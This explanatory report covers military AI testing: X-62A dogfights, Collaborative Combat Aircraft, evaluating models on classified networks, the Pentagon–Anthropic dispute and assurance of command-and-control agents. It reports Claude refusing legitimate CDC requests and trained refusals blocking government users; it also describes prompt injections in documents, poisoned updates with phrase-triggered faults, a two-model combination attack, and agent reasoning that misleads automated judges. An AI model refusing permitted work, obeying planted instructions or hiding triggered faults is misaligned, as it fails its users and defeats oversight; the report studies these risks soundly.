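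The team made 21 flights in three periods up to September 2023 and reprogrammed the AI agents almost daily, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*. The flights began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones, and ended with nose-to-nose passes against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in just over a second.

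Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disconnect the AI, but according to the Air Force they never had to do so during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but the jet also has automatic "safety trips" that monitor more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches one of these limits, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the jet and hands control to the safety pilot. The Air Force's account does not include how often the automatic trips activated.

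The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the team did not change them when it added the AI. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every flight had therefore counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than normal F-16 flying. The flights are good evidence that a proven safeguard lets a team test unproven software on a real fighter. They provide much less evidence about the software's reliability, because the team changed more than 100,000 lines of code over the 21 flights and could hardly pool the results as trials of one system.

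It is also unclear how well the AI fought, because neither DARPA nor the Air Force said who won (The Washington Times, 2024). An AI agent had earlier beaten a human pilot 5–0 in a simulator, but nobody had yet trained that agent to follow the rules that keep pilots safe. The score is therefore a poor guide to how the AI performed in the real dogfights, where it had to follow those rules.

### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

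The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside piloted ones. The first prototypes were General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A. The YFQ-42A first flew in August 2025. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that the YFQ-44A followed in October and flew semi-autonomously from the start.

On 6 April 2026 a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after taking off from its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. The crash destroyed the aircraft but injured nobody. The manufacturer and the Air Force investigated together and found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. Engineers changed the software, and "technical authorities endorsed the software changes" before flights resumed about six weeks later, according to a company statement quoted by Defense One (2026).

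In that explanation, the company did not attribute the crash to a learned component. Its president said in an interview with Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, that the fault was in a new autopilot for hard manoeuvres. The company's standard autopilot had flown nearly 700,000 sorties on slower drones, and the new one only about 43. The standard autopilot's record was little evidence that the new one was safe, because the design and the type of flying had changed. The new autopilot also applies the limits that protect the aircraft from damaging commands, so the failure was in the layer that is supposed to be trustworthy whatever the software above it does, and the aircraft would have crashed even with a perfectly good AI pilot.

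The Air Force drew a more positive lesson. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said in Breaking Defense's *General Atomics CCA drone returns to flight* that the crash supported the decision to "accept acquisition/test risk instead of operational risk". He has a point, since losing an uncrewed prototype over a desert does less harm than discovering in wartime a fault that could ground a whole fleet. But the trade works only if the tests are demanding and numerous enough to find such faults before the fleet is built.

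In June 2026, about four weeks after the YFQ-42A resumed flying, the Air Force ordered both aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts*, reports that the order came months ahead of schedule and that the Air Force described both designs as ready for full-scale manufacturing. The contract covers three production lots, and the Air Force has not disclosed how it will divide them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. By the end of July, the first jet built at Anduril's Ohio factory had left the production line, as Ryan (2026) reported in *Air Force CCA Aircraft Move Into Early Production*.

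The Air Force has also expanded its plans, from more than 150 CCAs by the end of the decade in June, according to Defence Industry Europe, to at least 500 by 2032 in September, as Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*.

The Air Force is buying the mission software separately from the aircraft, using a pool of six companies. *US DAF awards contracts for Collaborative Combat Aircraft and software* (Singsit, 2026) describes two six-month competitions, with a main supplier expected by summer 2027. By then, factories will have been building the aircraft for about a year. Separating the two makes it easier to replace poor software, and an autopilot with its own limits saves airworthiness officials from starting again with each supplier. But tests of the airframe with one company's software establish little about how it will fight with another's.

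The flight tests became more ambitious after the production decision. D'Urso (2026), in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*, reported that an F-22 pilot took control of a YFQ-44A in the air in early October. In November, Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, reported that CCAs had flown together using Shield AI's Hivemind software and had practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see. On 1 December, Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported that a YFQ-42A had fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay. These tests show that the aircraft can do something once, and the Air Force has published no success rates. The Sergeant York also went into production before its most realistic tests, although its builders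 could not fix its faults with a software update.

### Airspace, safety pilots and scarce aircraft

The YFQ-42A fired its missile over the Mojave Desert at a simulated target. Simulated opponents help when airspace is limited. Two jets that start 80 kilometres apart and head towards each other, each flying at 250 metres a second, pass after 160 seconds and then need room to turn around. An uncrewed aircraft also has no pilot to look out for other traffic, so test teams usually keep it in restricted airspace, which they share with other programmes.

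The safety rules for learned software narrow the tests further. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) examined the hazards of a plan to let a neural network fly as a wingman. The plan confined the AI to a test range and a band of altitudes, with one other aircraft and no enemy. The team would plan every scenario in advance and try it in simulation, and a safety pilot would be ready to take over. These precautions are sensible for a first flight, but they exclude most of what makes combat difficult, such as surprise, jamming and an opponent who doesn't act as planned.

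A safety pilot is a limited safeguard because a person can't reliably assess and correct a mistake in the one second available when two jets pass nose to nose. The X-62A therefore needs automatic trips. The pilot's body also limits how hard and how long the AI can manoeuvre. CCAs have nobody on board, which removes that limit but also means a serious fault may destroy the aircraft, as one did in April.

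Suitable aircraft are scarce too. The X-62A is the only one of its kind, and *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that testing on it takes too much time and money to support plans for more than a thousand collaborative combat aircraft. The paper adds that the jet lacks real-world sensors and has not flown against uncooperative opponents. At the pace of the dogfight trials, 21 flights in ten months, a team would need nearly 12 years to complete the 299 failure-free flights needed to show 99% reliability.

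The Air Force is trying to ease this bottleneck by converting several ordinary F-16s. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had flown one of them at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The conversion kit automates the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA plans to use these aircraft to test several AI agents together. These tests should produce far more flight data than a single X-62A can, though each jet will still need a pilot in the cockpit and a place to fly.

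## Evaluating AI on classified data and networks

Security officials decide whether software may run on a military network, just as airworthiness officials decide whether it may be used in flight. A commercial language model starts out on public internet servers that its developer controls. To help an intelligence analyst, it has to move to a network with no internet connection, where it is hard to test because it runs on computers the developer can't access and works on documents the developer may never read.

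### From the public internet to a secret network

Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, has the best-documented route into government use because a lawsuit put much of it on the record. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025, the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through other companies' platforms.

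A company needs a facility clearance before it can do classified work, and a government agency or cleared contractor has to sponsor it. Investigators then look into its owners, directors, foreign ties and physical security. Anthropic's vetting for Top Secret work took 18 months. Each employee who handles secrets also needs a personal clearance, and even then may see only what the job requires. As a result, a developer may have very few engineers who can examine a problem on a secret network.

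The Pentagon grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. Impact Levels 4 and 5 cover controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled designs, and Level 6 covers information up to Secret. Top Secret material is kept on separate networks that have their own approvals. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for Levels 4 and 5.

An authority to operate covers a whole system: the model, the servers, the user accounts and the software that connects them. Security staff first rate how much damage a leak, an undetected change or an outage would do. They choose protections to match, such as encryption and access logs, and engineers install them. An assessor then tests the protections, and a senior official reads the results and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Because testers can't try a system on a secret network until it has permission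 to be there, the official can also grant a temporary permission for testing only. An authority to operate is a judgement about security, so a model that often gives false answers could still hold one.

The people who test the system on the most sensitive data have to work in a specially built secure room. They leave their phones outside and have no internet access, so an engineer has to leave the room to look something up online.

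Copying the model's weights is the easy part. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take a little over two hours to send to the secret network over a one-way link carrying a billion bits a second. Staff can check that nobody altered the file on the way by comparing its digital fingerprint on both sides, but this doesn't show what the developer trained the model to do.

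After the transfer, Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down, or see what users type, according to evidence that the Pentagon did not rebut. The model is static, so to update it Anthropic has to train a complete replacement. The cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and their own evaluations on each new model before approving it for use. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with a baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and only responds to feedback and requests.

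Other steps can take less or more time than the clearance. Cameron Stanley, then the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that his office had cut the time to award one flexible type of contract from years to as little as 45 days. New computing infrastructure takes three to five years, so the Pentagon is also using capacity that industry already has. The goal of deploying new models within 30 days is therefore realistic only for a vendor that has already completed the slow steps. A newcomer whose clearance takes as long as Anthropic's would miss about 18 monthly releases.

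### What secrecy does to the evidence

Suppose an analyst notices that a model reverses the meaning of a certain kind of intercepted message. On a commercial service, the analyst would send the developer the message and the wrong answer, and engineers would rerun the message until they found the cause. On a secret network, the analyst can't send either. A cleared official may describe the fault in general terms, and the engineers can write an imitation message, but the imitation may leave out the detail that caused the error.

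In 2025 Claude refused some legitimate requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic learned of the problem and worked with its partners and the government to fix it. A similar pattern would be harder for Anthropic to notice on Claude Gov. A monitor there records risk scores for users' prompts, but Anthropic can't see the scores, so it would depend on someone inside to notice the pattern and report it.

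Secrecy also makes programmes repeat one another's work. A security official on one network doesn't have to accept another official's evidence, and testers in one programme may not be cleared to read about a failure in another. Allies can see American results only if someone approves their release. Otherwise, an ally that buys the same system must repeat the tests or trust the seller. Sharing is easier when governments plan for it from the start. Stanley described a digital environment, built by the Pentagon with its European command, that the United States, NATO and the European Union use to coordinate aid and training for Ukraine.

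Outsiders get claims they can't check. Stanley told Congress that two data and targeting systems had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and had compressed targeting "from days into seconds". He said the question was no longer whether the technology works. His figures measure volume and speed, but not how often the software proposed a wrong target or how often an officer caught the mistake, which a tester would most want to know. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the command in charge used Claude, through the targeting platform Maven Smart System, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The missing error rate matters more at that volume, because even 2% would mean about 20 wrong targets in a day.

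Public benchmarks can't replace testing on classified data. Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models invented answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, depending on the model. Newer models may do better, but the spread is a reason not to assume that skill at one task carries over to another. Classified work is full of abbreviations, sensor formats and place names that rarely appear in public text.

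A model can be tested on the secret task itself, but cleared experts who can grade its answers are scarce. If they have time to grade only 50 answers and find 40 correct, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 90%. If the model scored 88% on a public benchmark, that score falls within the range, so evaluators couldn't tell whether the model does worse on the secret task. With 500 graded answers and the same 80% success rate, the range narrows to about 76% to 83%, and the drop is clearly real.

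Training models on classified data may further limit outside testing. The Pentagon plans large computing centres to train such models, and smaller regional ones to adapt models to local equipment and dialects. A model trained on secret documents can reveal parts of them, so its weights have to stay secret too. Outside researchers could not test these models, though they can at least test the public relatives of today's models.

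### Keeping secrets and still learning something

Some of this secrecy is unavoidable. A test of whether a model can help design a nuclear weapon needs questions that point towards the hard steps and an answer key that is dangerous. A list of the model's failures would also help an enemy, as it would with a target recogniser. Secrecy can even improve a test, for the same reason that testers withhold the independent test set from developers.

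Stand-in data can preserve much of the value of classified data. In 2025 Anthropic described a project with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. The agency's experts drew up a list of warning signs that they could share. Anthropic used the list to generate artificial conversations and built a filter that recognises dangerous nuclear questions, without needing the secret answers.

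A team has to check imitation data against real classified data, much as it would check a simulation against live flights. Suppose three models score 90%, 80% and 70% on imitation intelligence reports, and 60%, 75% and 50% on real ones. The imitation reports correctly identify the weakest model, but a buyer relying on them would choose the first model even though the second does better on real reports. Cleared testers can run this comparison on the classified network and tell the developer only that the imitation reports are too easy for the first model, which gives the developer something to work on without revealing classified information.

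Testers can also publish the method and withhold the data. In 2026, a Pentagon task force on defence against small drones released an unclassified version of its test criteria to standardise evaluation and pool data, according to the Department of War's *JIATF 401 Publishes Testing and Evaluation Criteria to Inform Future Demonstrations*. Firms can then prepare for the same test, and units that run it can compare results. The Department of Defense's *Gold Standard Science Report* (2025) describes a stricter rule for research, which requires data plans to contain enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Security and classification can override the Pentagon's duty to disclose data, so this rule will often not help with classified evaluations.

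Public summaries of classified tests are an older compromise. In its entry on American missile defences, DOT&E publicly listed capabilities the system had demonstrated, such as tracking a complex ballistic missile threat with a particular radar, and kept further detail and recommendations for a classified report. Readers learn that a test took place and roughly what it showed, and members of Congress with access to the classified report can check whether the summary was fair. A comparable summary for a language model might give the types of task, the number of trials and the broad range of error rates, but not the test questions.

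### Who evaluates frontier models

Government bodies test frontier models, the most capable ones available, mainly to find out whether a model would be dangerous in an enemy's hands and whether it is good enough for their own staff to use. A model can easily be both dangerous and unsuitable for staff, for example if it is very good at finding software flaws but summarises intelligence badly.

The civilian evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, which is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards body. Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that President Biden's 2024 memorandum routed voluntary testing of frontier models through NIST. In September 2025 the centre released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on DeepSeek's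 most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their material. The finding is useful to a defence buyer, but it comes from unclassified tasks.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, has an AI Security Center. The NSA and allied agencies have published general advice on deploying AI securely and protecting the data it relies on. The advice covers risks that buyers should guard against but does not evaluate the performance of particular models.

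An executive order of 2 June 2026 calls for a classified benchmarking process to measure how well models can carry out cyber attacks and to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models", according to the defence newsletter *Cloud, Cyber, and AI Capabilities*. Developers could then choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before its release. That is enough time for thousands of automated trials but not for much work by human experts in secure rooms. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can stay out.

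The Pentagon and its contractors must judge whether a model suits military work, and their workload has grown. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon raised the number of frontier AI vendors authorised for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon did not add evaluation staff, facilities or legal capacity to match. If every vendor released one new model a month, evaluators would have 96 models a year to assess instead of 12, before counting the different tasks each model might do.

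### NSPM-11's testing provisions

The June 2026 presidential memorandum NSPM-11, which also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, brings more of this testing inside the security agencies. It sets deadlines of 90 and 120 days, which fell on 3 September and 3 October.

| Task | Due | Responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Classified annex on sensitive issues | 3 September | Not specified |
| Roadmap for secure computing, including an AI test range | 3 September | President's science adviser and budget director |
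| Policy for governing AI on national security systems | 3 September | Budget director and an interagency committee on such systems |
| Standard methods for testing AI | 3 October | Pentagon, through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Strategy for AI risk, with basic security practices | 3 October | Pentagon, NSA director and Director of National Intelligence |
| First exchanges of data and models across secure networks | 3 October | The same three and the Energy Department |

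The standard methods could matter most. At present, two agencies may test the same model in different ways, and neither can use the other's results. A common method would let the second agency start from the first one's evidence, and the exchanges could give them a place to share that evidence. The methods also have to cover how to maintain a high-security system and confirm that it still conforms after its first approval. Pass marks would still have to depend on how the system is used, because an error rate that is acceptable for sorting supply requests may be unacceptable for choosing targets.

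The memorandum required only a plan that should include a test range, "subject to the availability of appropriations", so delivering the plan on time would not have created a place to test.

It is not publicly clear how much of this the agencies have delivered. They could have met several of the deadlines without announcing it, because the annex is classified and two White House officials review the test methods before publication "where appropriate". This matters to vendors because they can't prepare for a test whose method they haven't seen.

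The memorandum names the officials who must write the test methods and the risk strategy, so Kane and Chaudhry go too far in criticising it for not naming an office responsible for assurance, the work of showing that AI is reliable and controllable. Their criticism about funding is stronger, because the memorandum itself provides no money. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the NSA, is more favourable and sees the memorandum as an attempt to "build the means to trust" technology that the government buys but did not make. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive, sees more continuity than change in the policy, but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out.

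### Who may test, change or stop a model

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. Agencies must also ensure that no one can materially alter the system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule applies even if a vendor has no intention of using such a capability.

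A rule that vendors must get approval before changing or withdrawing a model is easier to satisfy when the government holds a copy on a closed network. If soldiers use a model on the vendor's own servers, the vendor can cut them off or replace the model overnight. It can do neither when the government holds the copy, so the agency can test a new version beside the old one, keep the old one if the new one is worse, and choose when to switch. The rule helps testers as well as commanders because it keeps the system in use the same as the one they tested. However, a developer that discovers a dangerous flaw must wait for approval before fixing it.

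Refusals learned in training are harder to classify because they prevent some uses without anyone at the company intervening. They may also be unpredictable, so testers have to look for them as they would for any other failure, by submitting many realistic requests.

Agencies must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. They can grant waivers of up to a year, including for test and evaluation, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. With a waiver, an agency could keep studying a vendor's model after it stopped relying on the model. Crowell & Moring reads the termination clause as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is less explicit, and a company that openly refused one contract term might argue that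 this was not a repeated pattern.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a "supply chain risk". Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that this label is more typical for firms suspected of ties to hostile governments. The formal decision followed on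 3 March, and Pentagon offices had 180 days to remove the company's products.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and commanders, not a supplier, decide which lawful operations to conduct. Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and these have blocked government users' requests more than once. During an overseas operation, an Anthropic executive asked another contractor about the use of Claude, which left officials unsure whether they could count on it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, also said the company had expected the Pentagon to call in real time for an exception to its limits. The main technical worry is that the next version of the model might contain a hidden fault. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues more moderately that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a vendor that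 "reserves control over lawful military uses" creates operational uncertainty.

Anthropic answers that its two limits were open contract terms, not sabotage, and that it had no technical means of enforcing them. It knew from training and testing its models how they fail, and judged them too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. It also thought existing law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. Its chief executive told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the use of Claude in the operation in question, and had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

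The evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question of who controls a deployed model. Michael first warned that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. The government later dropped that argument and relied on the danger of a poisoned update, which is real and which testing can't remove. Even thousands of clean trials provide no evidence about a fault triggered only by a particular phrase if no tester types it. But the same applies to every vendor's model, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box", so the remaining issue was whether officials trusted the company.

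Two courts gave opposite answers, partly because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) stressed in its appeal brief that the laws are separate authorities. The first, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. The second, from 2018, refers to "any person" and includes anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. An American company in a contract dispute fits the second definition much more easily.

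On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic under the first law. The judge found that the government had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism. The judge also found that the Pentagon had failed to explain why milder measures would not be enough. It had also let Michael write the risk assessment, the judge found, although its own rules gave that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum after the announcement. The Pentagon also did not explain in its record why its own tests of each new model would not be enough to find hidden biases. The day after the formal decision, Michael had emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

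A month later, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the second law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that officials had ample support for seeing a national security risk in Claude's built-in restrictions and the doubt over the operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority also rejected the free-speech claim, reasoning that the Pentagon had given Anthropic more work during the years it campaigned for AI safety and acted only when the company refused an essential term, according to the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought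 the law did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not reach the free-speech claim.

The wording of the laws only partly explains why the courts split, since they also disagreed about the government's motive. The timing supports the appeals court's view that the refusal led to the ban. But a refusal would better explain a decision to buy from another company than an order barring military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no legal basis.

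The government has also acted inconsistently. The nuclear agency that had worked with Anthropic on the filter issued stop-work orders to the company after the ban. Yet in April officials were discussing cooperation on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model with strong cyber skills, and news reports cited by the California court said the NSA had begun deploying it.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court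 to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless the full court takes the case, the exclusion stands under the 2018 law. Neither outcome would settle who sets the limits on military use of a commercial model, a role Nguyen argues Congress should take.

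## Testing AI agents for command and control

Testers can grade a chatbot's reply to a question about enemy ships in a strait. An AI agent given the same question decides which databases to search, requests a radar picture and compares it with its notes from the day before. It may then ask another agent to estimate fuel needs before it drafts options for the commander. Testers have to judge this whole sequence, which researchers call a trajectory, because a sensible option may rest on a source that the agent should never have relied on.

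Militaries want AI agents for command and control, the work of directing forces to carry out a mission. Command means setting the aim, and control means adjusting the plan as events unfold. An agent that reorders priorities overnight is exercising control, even if no officer decided to delegate it.

### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a project to bring agents into its headquarters. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Pentagon's AI office leads the project with the commands responsible for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The project builds on Palantir's work on the Maven Smart System and Lumbra's technology for coordinating agents. Federal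 News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes the aim as embedding agents in command systems such as Maven.

Besides proposing targets, the agents will support operational planning under human supervision, according to MeriTalk. CDAO describes their scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". It planned to establish a common framework for agents and expected to deploy the first targeting agents within the first year.

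The announcement says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. If so, Agent Network probably doesn't need the senior review under Directive 3000.09. But an agent still influences the commander's choice when it chooses which reports to read and which three options to show.

The Pentagon also promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and fielding. It did not describe the tests, say who would run them or set a standard for the agents to meet. Its binding manual on testing AI is of limited help because it excludes generative AI, which the agents very probably use. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

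### From test results to behaviour in the field

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) cite the launch of Agent Network and ask how much confidence current test methods can justify in such systems. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 test practices. They counted a practice only if the document explained what testers examine, at which stage and against what criterion. The researchers then identified each method's assumptions about the test article, the exact version of the system under test. They kept only the eight assumptions that a document stated or directly implied.

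They also interviewed about a dozen people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy, whom they found through personal connections. The interviews added context, but the findings rest mainly on public documents. Classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems, and formal documents often leave out what experienced testers do. The researchers did not test any agents, but inferred the difficulties from what agents do and what the methods require. The study therefore shows where the public case for an agent is weak, but not how often agents fail.

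An assurance case has three parts. The claims state what must be true for the system to be acceptable, the evidence is what testers observed, and the argument explains why that evidence supports a claim about the system in service. According to Richard and colleagues, the argument is the weak part of an assurance case for an AI agent.

Suppose a navy wants to claim that an agent identifies at least 99% of ships correctly. Testers run 299 independent trials without an error, which is enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. But each trial started with an empty memory and the same 12 data feeds. After a month at sea, the agent has thousands of its own notes and draws on 15 feeds. The results still hold for the conditions tested, but nobody has shown that the agent behaves the same way now. Another 299 trials of the same kind would not help, because they would also start with an empty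 memory.

A truck recogniser can also meet conditions its testers never tried, but its work does not change it. Testers can therefore keep relying on their results until the surroundings change or a developer updates the software. An agent's own work can change it, which can also make its test results out of date.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

The study sorts the assumptions into four groups. Specifiability is whether testers can describe the system well enough in advance to design tests for it, and stability is whether that description stays accurate. Composability is whether tests of the parts show how the whole behaves, and supervisability is whether a person can control the system in practice.

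| Group | What testers normally assume | How an agent weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can sort possible behaviour into classes and test a sample of each | It combines actions in new ways |
| Specifiability | They know what kinds of input the system will receive | It chooses its own sources |
| Specifiability | The set of connected systems is fixed | It can gain tools and partners after approval |
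| Stability | Repeated trials are independent results of one stable process | An early difference affects every later step |
| Stability | Results stay valid until someone declares a change | Its memory changes its behaviour without a new version |
| Stability | The objective stays the same | It reorders priorities as events unfold |
| Composability | The tested parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Agents pass each other free text, which has no fixed format |
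| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and has time to stop it | It acts faster and changes more than one person can follow |

The paper illustrates the problem of specifiability with an agent that reallocates units across a theatre of war. The agent proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit screening the main attacking force, an hour before the attack. Both actions reassign a single unit, so a tester who sorts actions by type would put them in the same class and might test only the harmless one. Testers can list every unit and every data feed, but not every plan the agent could make from them.

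If an agent chooses different sensors in fog than in clear weather, testers can't easily tell whether the fog or the change of sensors caused a mistake. The documents it finds may also contain hidden instructions. Even a correctly formatted file can include an instruction to ignore a certain ship, and a language model may follow it.

To illustrate stability, the paper describes an agent that maintains a picture of the sea across changes of watch. The officer coming on duty inherits a mix of sensor data and the agent's conclusions from it. If the agent guessed at two in the morning that a contact was a fishing boat, by eight o'clock the guess may look like a sighting. Nobody has altered the software, so the configuration records show no change and nothing prompts a new test. Freezing the agent's memory would keep the test results valid but remove the continuity that made the agent useful.

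Long tasks also amplify small differences. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error makes the task fail, it completes 82% of 20-step tasks and 61% of 50-step tasks. Real agents may catch some of their errors, or make later ones more likely, so testers have to run the whole task rather than calculate its success rate from single steps. Two staffs that give a planning agent the same problem may get different plans, even if neither has made a mistake.

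Testers may not be able to tell good behaviour from bad by looking at the result. An agent that orders fuel moved from one brigade to another may have responded correctly to new intelligence or misunderstood what the commander wanted, and the order looks the same in both cases.

The example of poor composability is a planning agent that divides the planning of supplies, strikes and intelligence collection among three subagents. Each produces a plan that is sound on its own, but the supply plan may assume that a brigade reaches the port on Tuesday while the strike plan has it at the front on Monday. Testing each subagent separately would not reveal the conflict. Human planners might have noticed it while talking to each other, but the coordinating agent has replaced those conversations.

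Combining agents can also undo protections that work individually. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker who combined two apparently safe models obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied with less than 3% of the requests when attacked alone. The attacker chose the combination, so these figures don't predict how a military system would behave, but they show that testing each model separately is not enough. Testing every combination of agent states soon becomes impractical. If each agent can work normally, use stale data or fail outright, three agents have 27 joint states and ten have 59,049.

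The paper's example for supervisability is again the agent that reallocates units. It makes most of its proposals when the fighting is heaviest and officers have least time to check them. If it makes 60 an hour and an officer needs three minutes to assess each one, the officer can properly check only 20 and must approve, reject or ignore the other 40 without doing so. A high approval rate could mean that the agent is reliable or that the officer has stopped reading the proposals. The researchers suggest recording how often officers reject proposals, and why. Planting wrong proposals, as testers do with target recognisers, would also help.

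The study does not examine supervision further, because measuring it requires experiments with people and a stable baseline for the agent. This is a large omission, because the Pentagon's assurance that commanders decide everything depends on how well they can supervise.

Human staffs have most of the same faults as agents. Officers choose their own sources, remember things wrongly and misread orders, yet armies don't require 299 error-free trials of a new major. They rely on training, exercises and superiors who know the officer's weaknesses. This is a good argument against expecting perfect repeatability from agents. However, different officers tend to make different mistakes, while an army can install the same faulty agent in every headquarters within a day. The study raises a similar concern about buying many systems built on one or two models, because those systems could all fail together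 for the same reason.

### Claims that testers could support

No public evidence supports a broad claim that an agent is reliable in command and control. Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims, which together cover every group except supervisability. They think testers could support such claims once the methods mature, though many of the methods come from preprints and nobody has validated them in a military headquarters.

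A programme can start by limiting the agent's mission. It might claim only that the agent can propose moves for maintenance units in one division's area, using six named data feeds, for up to three days at a time. Testers can sample the situations in that job much more thoroughly than those in "planning" as a whole. The idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers state the roads, weather and speeds the car can handle. It works less well in war, because an enemy will try to create conditions that the programme left out.

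Testers also have to judge how the agent reached its answer. They can write rules about the order of events, such as requiring the agent to check the list of protected sites before it proposes a target. A computer can apply such a rule to thousands of recorded runs, however the agent words its answer. Judging whether a plan was wise is harder to automate. Experts can do it, but they are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use another language model as the judge.

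These automated judges are not yet good enough to certify a system. In the first benchmark to compare them with expert assessments of agents, none did well on every type of task. Their verdicts can change when someone rewords the instructions without changing the meaning. An agent's written reasoning can also mislead them. In one study, altering the reasoning but not the actions raised the rate of false positives by up to 90%. The researchers recommend using such judges to explore results and pick out runs for people to examine.

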